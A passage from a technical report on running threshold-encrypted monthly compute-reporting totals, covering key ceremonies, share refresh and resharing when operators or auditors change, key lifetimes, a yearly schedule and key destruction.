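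Another check confirms that the quorum is three operators. The operators' shares should lie on a parabola, and the product of their last commitments is g raised to the coefficient of x². If that product were 1, the coefficient would be 0, the parabola would be a straight line, and two operators would be enough. The toy parabola was 10 + 7x + 6x², so the product is 2^6, which reduces to 18 in the toy group, and two operators are not enough.

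For the trial total, A could encrypt 1, B 10, C 100 and D 1,000. The answer should be 1,111. If it is 1,011, the software has left out C's report, and if it is 1,211, it has counted C's twice.

*Secrecy and Verifiability* cites the IACR's lost key as evidence that cryptographically sound systems can still fail for operational reasons, so the rehearsal should test people as well as software. Over four rounds, each operator leaves the room once, and the regulator's and auditor's staff take turns sitting out, so that all ten shares are tested. The devices must then block any further trials, or somebody could later submit Operator D's real report as a "test".

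Before sealing a spare copy of a share, its holder checks it by raising g to the power of the copied share and comparing the result with the value that anyone can compute from the commitments. Ten shares with one spare each make 20 copies, and the transcript should list the serial number of every device and card that holds a copy.

The transcript should leave out the encrypted messages in which share-holders sent one another pieces of their shares. Someone who later obtained a holder's private message key could decrypt those pieces and rebuild a share the holder had destroyed. The holders should therefore erase their message keys before they leave and make new ones when next needed.

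### Where a Paillier version takes longer

With Paillier, step 3 becomes the longest part of the day, because the key-holders have to create a modulus N that none of them can factor. The regulator has a veto, so the factors have to stay secret even if the auditor and all four operators collude. That rules out the faster protocols, which assume that most participants are honest.

Chen, Cohen and colleagues calculated the traffic needed for a 3,072-bit N with protection against cheating. On a 10-gigabit network inside the room, sending that traffic would take 46 seconds with two participants and 71 minutes with 16, not counting computation. The time for six would fall between these. The organizers could inspect the devices the day before and leave them running overnight under guard.

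Step 4 also takes longer, because the participants have to check the record of the whole search for N.

### Which event calls for which action

The regulator has three of the ten shares, the auditor has three and the operators have four. Most events concern only one of these groups, and the others can carry on as usual.

| Event | Action | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| An official leaves the regulator or the auditor | Share refresh, with a successor taking over the device | That organization's share-holders |
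| One share may have leaked | Share refresh, after rebuilding the device | The affected group |
| One share is lost | Resharing under the same rule | The rest of the affected group |
| An operator joins | Resharing from 3-of-4 to 4-of-5 | At least three old operators and the newcomer |
| An operator leaves | Resharing from 3-of-4 to 2-of-3 | The three remaining operators |
| One operator buys another | Resharing from 3-of-4 to 2-of-3 | The three remaining companies |
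| The auditor's contract ends | Resharing to the new auditor, then a refresh across all three groups | Everyone |
| A quorum's shares may have leaked | Key replacement | Everyone |
| The algorithm or the random-number generator proves weak | Key replacement with a new scheme or new software | Everyone |
| Too many shares are lost | Key replacement, and operators encrypt any unopened figures again | Everyone |

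A device left unattended should be treated as compromised even if nothing seems wrong. *Certificate authority ceremonies*, the published instructions of the CCAT telescope project, which held its first ceremony in April 2026, treats the module holding the root key as compromised if it leaves the safe under uncontrolled conditions. IANA similarly treats a recovery share returned by a volunteer as compromised unless the evidence rules out tampering.

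Changing auditors takes an extra step because the outgoing firm could keep its old shares and rebuild its part of the key. In the toy system, the three groups' secrets were 3, 5 and 10. If the groups secretly add 4, 1 and −5, the secrets become 7, 6 and 5, which still add up to 18. The old auditor's 5 no longer adds up to 18 with the other two groups' new secrets. If the old auditor refuses to cooperate, it can also block resharing, and the groups then need a new key.

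Resharing works less well for an operator that leaves. Before D left, the regulator, the auditor and all three of D's rivals had to cooperate to decrypt one of its reports. D's old reports are still encrypted under the same key, but the new 2-of-3 rule requires two of those rivals instead of three. A newcomer has a similar problem, because three of the old operators could decrypt its first reports if they had kept their old shares. Operators would do better to join or leave when the key changes anyway.

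IANA's emergency plan for the root key treats theft and loss as separate events, and a plan for compute totals should do the same. After a theft, the key-holders need to know which months' reports are exposed and whom to warn. If a key is lost instead, the reports are still secret, and the key-holders' urgent job is to get the missing total. Barker and Barker also want the plan to name the people who will act and explain how they will get a new key.

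### How long each key should last

According to Barker and Barker, the worst key compromise is one that nobody detects. Replacing keys only when someone suspects a leak would miss such cases, so keys need a fixed lifetime, which NIST calls a cryptoperiod.

Their table has no entry for split keys that decrypt totals. The closest entries are for private keys that decrypt other keys in transit, which they suggest using for less than two years. They call such figures rough, and base them more on the chance that someone gets hold of a key than on the strength of the mathematics. A short lifetime limits what one stolen key exposes, but they advise that fewer, well-controlled changes may be safer than frequent, poorly controlled ones, because people make mistakes when they change keys by hand.

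Other organizations' schedules vary widely. ElectionGuard's earlier specification calls new keys for every election preferable but permits reuse if the guardians stay the same. A presentation at DNS-OARC, a group for DNS operators, gives three years as the intended interval for the root key, and CCAT plans on about ten. The last two are signing keys, though, which a thief couldn't use to read old reports.

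A compute system can change keys more often, because only four operators need to know about a new one. With ElGamal, creating a new key also takes about as much work as refreshing the shares of the old one. In both cases each holder deals out shares of a random polynomial, and the dealing differs only in that a refresh polynomial must be zero at x = 0. So it makes little sense to refresh an ElGamal key on a schedule when the same session could replace it. The holders can run these sessions remotely, using the devices and signing keys that everyone inspected at the annual gathering.

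Suppose a thief copies a quorum's shares on 11 July, when June's reports have been submitted but nobody has decrypted the total. The thief then leaves but keeps collecting encrypted reports. The table shows how many months of reports the thief could read.

| Schedule | Months exposed | Person-days per year |
|---|---|---|
| One key a year, refreshed every quarter | 12 | 57 |
| A new key every quarter | 3 | 57 |
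| A new key every month | 1 | 97 |
| A new key every month, always in person | 1 | 240 |

The last column is based on guesses that a gathering takes 18 people one day, opening a total takes eight people two hours, and a remote session takes ten people half a day. It leaves out preparation, software and audits.

Quarterly replacement looks like the best place to start, since it cuts the exposure by three-quarters for almost no extra work. Monthly keys would protect reports better, but they would add eight sessions a year in which someone could make a mistake. The parties could switch to monthly keys after a year without serious errors. With Paillier, every new key needs a new N, so it makes more sense to keep one N for the year and refresh the shares.

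Published budgets give only an upper limit on the cost of the DNS root's key ceremonies. PTI, the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA, budgeted $10.9 million for the year to June 2025, with 19 dedicated staff and the equivalent of 4.7 shared ones (PTI 2024). That covers all of IANA's work, including the allocation of internet addresses, and doesn't list ceremonies separately. PTI budgeted $0.5 million for travel and meetings of every kind. A compute system wouldn't need secure sites as elaborate as the root's, but it would have to pay for its own software and for outsiders to audit it, which could easily cost more than the ceremonies.

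### A year of monthly totals

Operators report each month's compute by the 10th of the following month, and the key-holders decrypt the total on the 13th. All six key-holders take part every time so that a lost share is discovered within a month, although decryption would still work with one operator absent.

| Month | Totals opened | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| January | December | Annual gathering with new devices, and the first-quarter key |
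| February and March | January and February | Practice the response to a leaked quorum |
| April | March | Remote session for the second-quarter key |
| May and June | April and May | Inspect safes and seals |
| July | June | Remote session for the third-quarter key |
| August and September | July and August | Review the scheme, key size and reporting unit |
| October | September | Remote session for the fourth-quarter key |
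| November and December | October and November | Settle next year's list of operators, publish the script and order devices |

Whenever the key changes, the key-holders decrypt the last total under the old key, then create the new key and run the trials. They destroy the old shares only after the trials succeed. If a session fails, the old key stays in use for another month, so an operator that disrupts a session doesn't delay any totals.

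### Retiring a key

NIST's general advice is to keep backups of decryption keys for as long as anyone needs the encrypted information. Once the last total is out, nobody should need the individual figures, so the shares can go straight away:

1. The key-holders check the proofs for the last total and publish it.
2. Each share-holder erases the share from the laptop and shreds the card with the spare copy, in front of a witness from another organization. At the January gathering, they can also destroy the old laptops' storage.
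3. The witnesses tick off all 20 copies against the list of serial numbers and sign the result.
4. After three months for objections, the key-holders delete their copies of one another's encrypted reports. Each operator keeps its own report and the random number behind it, so that an inspector can still check what it reported.

If the parties delete the reports, nobody can repeat the addition afterwards. To keep that option, they could store the reports offline in a safe. Neither measure protects reports that somebody has already copied.

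The evidence of destruction is also weaker than it looks. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), a draft on erasing storage devices, describes the goal as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Barker and Barker warn that simple deletion may leave traces and that keys kept in memory for a long time can become "burned in". Shredding and overwriting only address the copies on the list, and nobody can prove that no other copy ever existed.

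The organizations should keep a permanent record of each key's name and dates of use. Barker and Barker note that if an old share turns up on a discarded laptop, such a record shows what the key protected.

Operator D doesn't have to trust everybody to destroy their shares. If the auditor's staff erased every copy of two of their three shares, the old key is unusable, even if everyone else kept theirs. The same is true of the regulator's staff. Any two operators can also make the key unusable by erasing their shares, so if D erases its own, it needs only one rival to have done the same.
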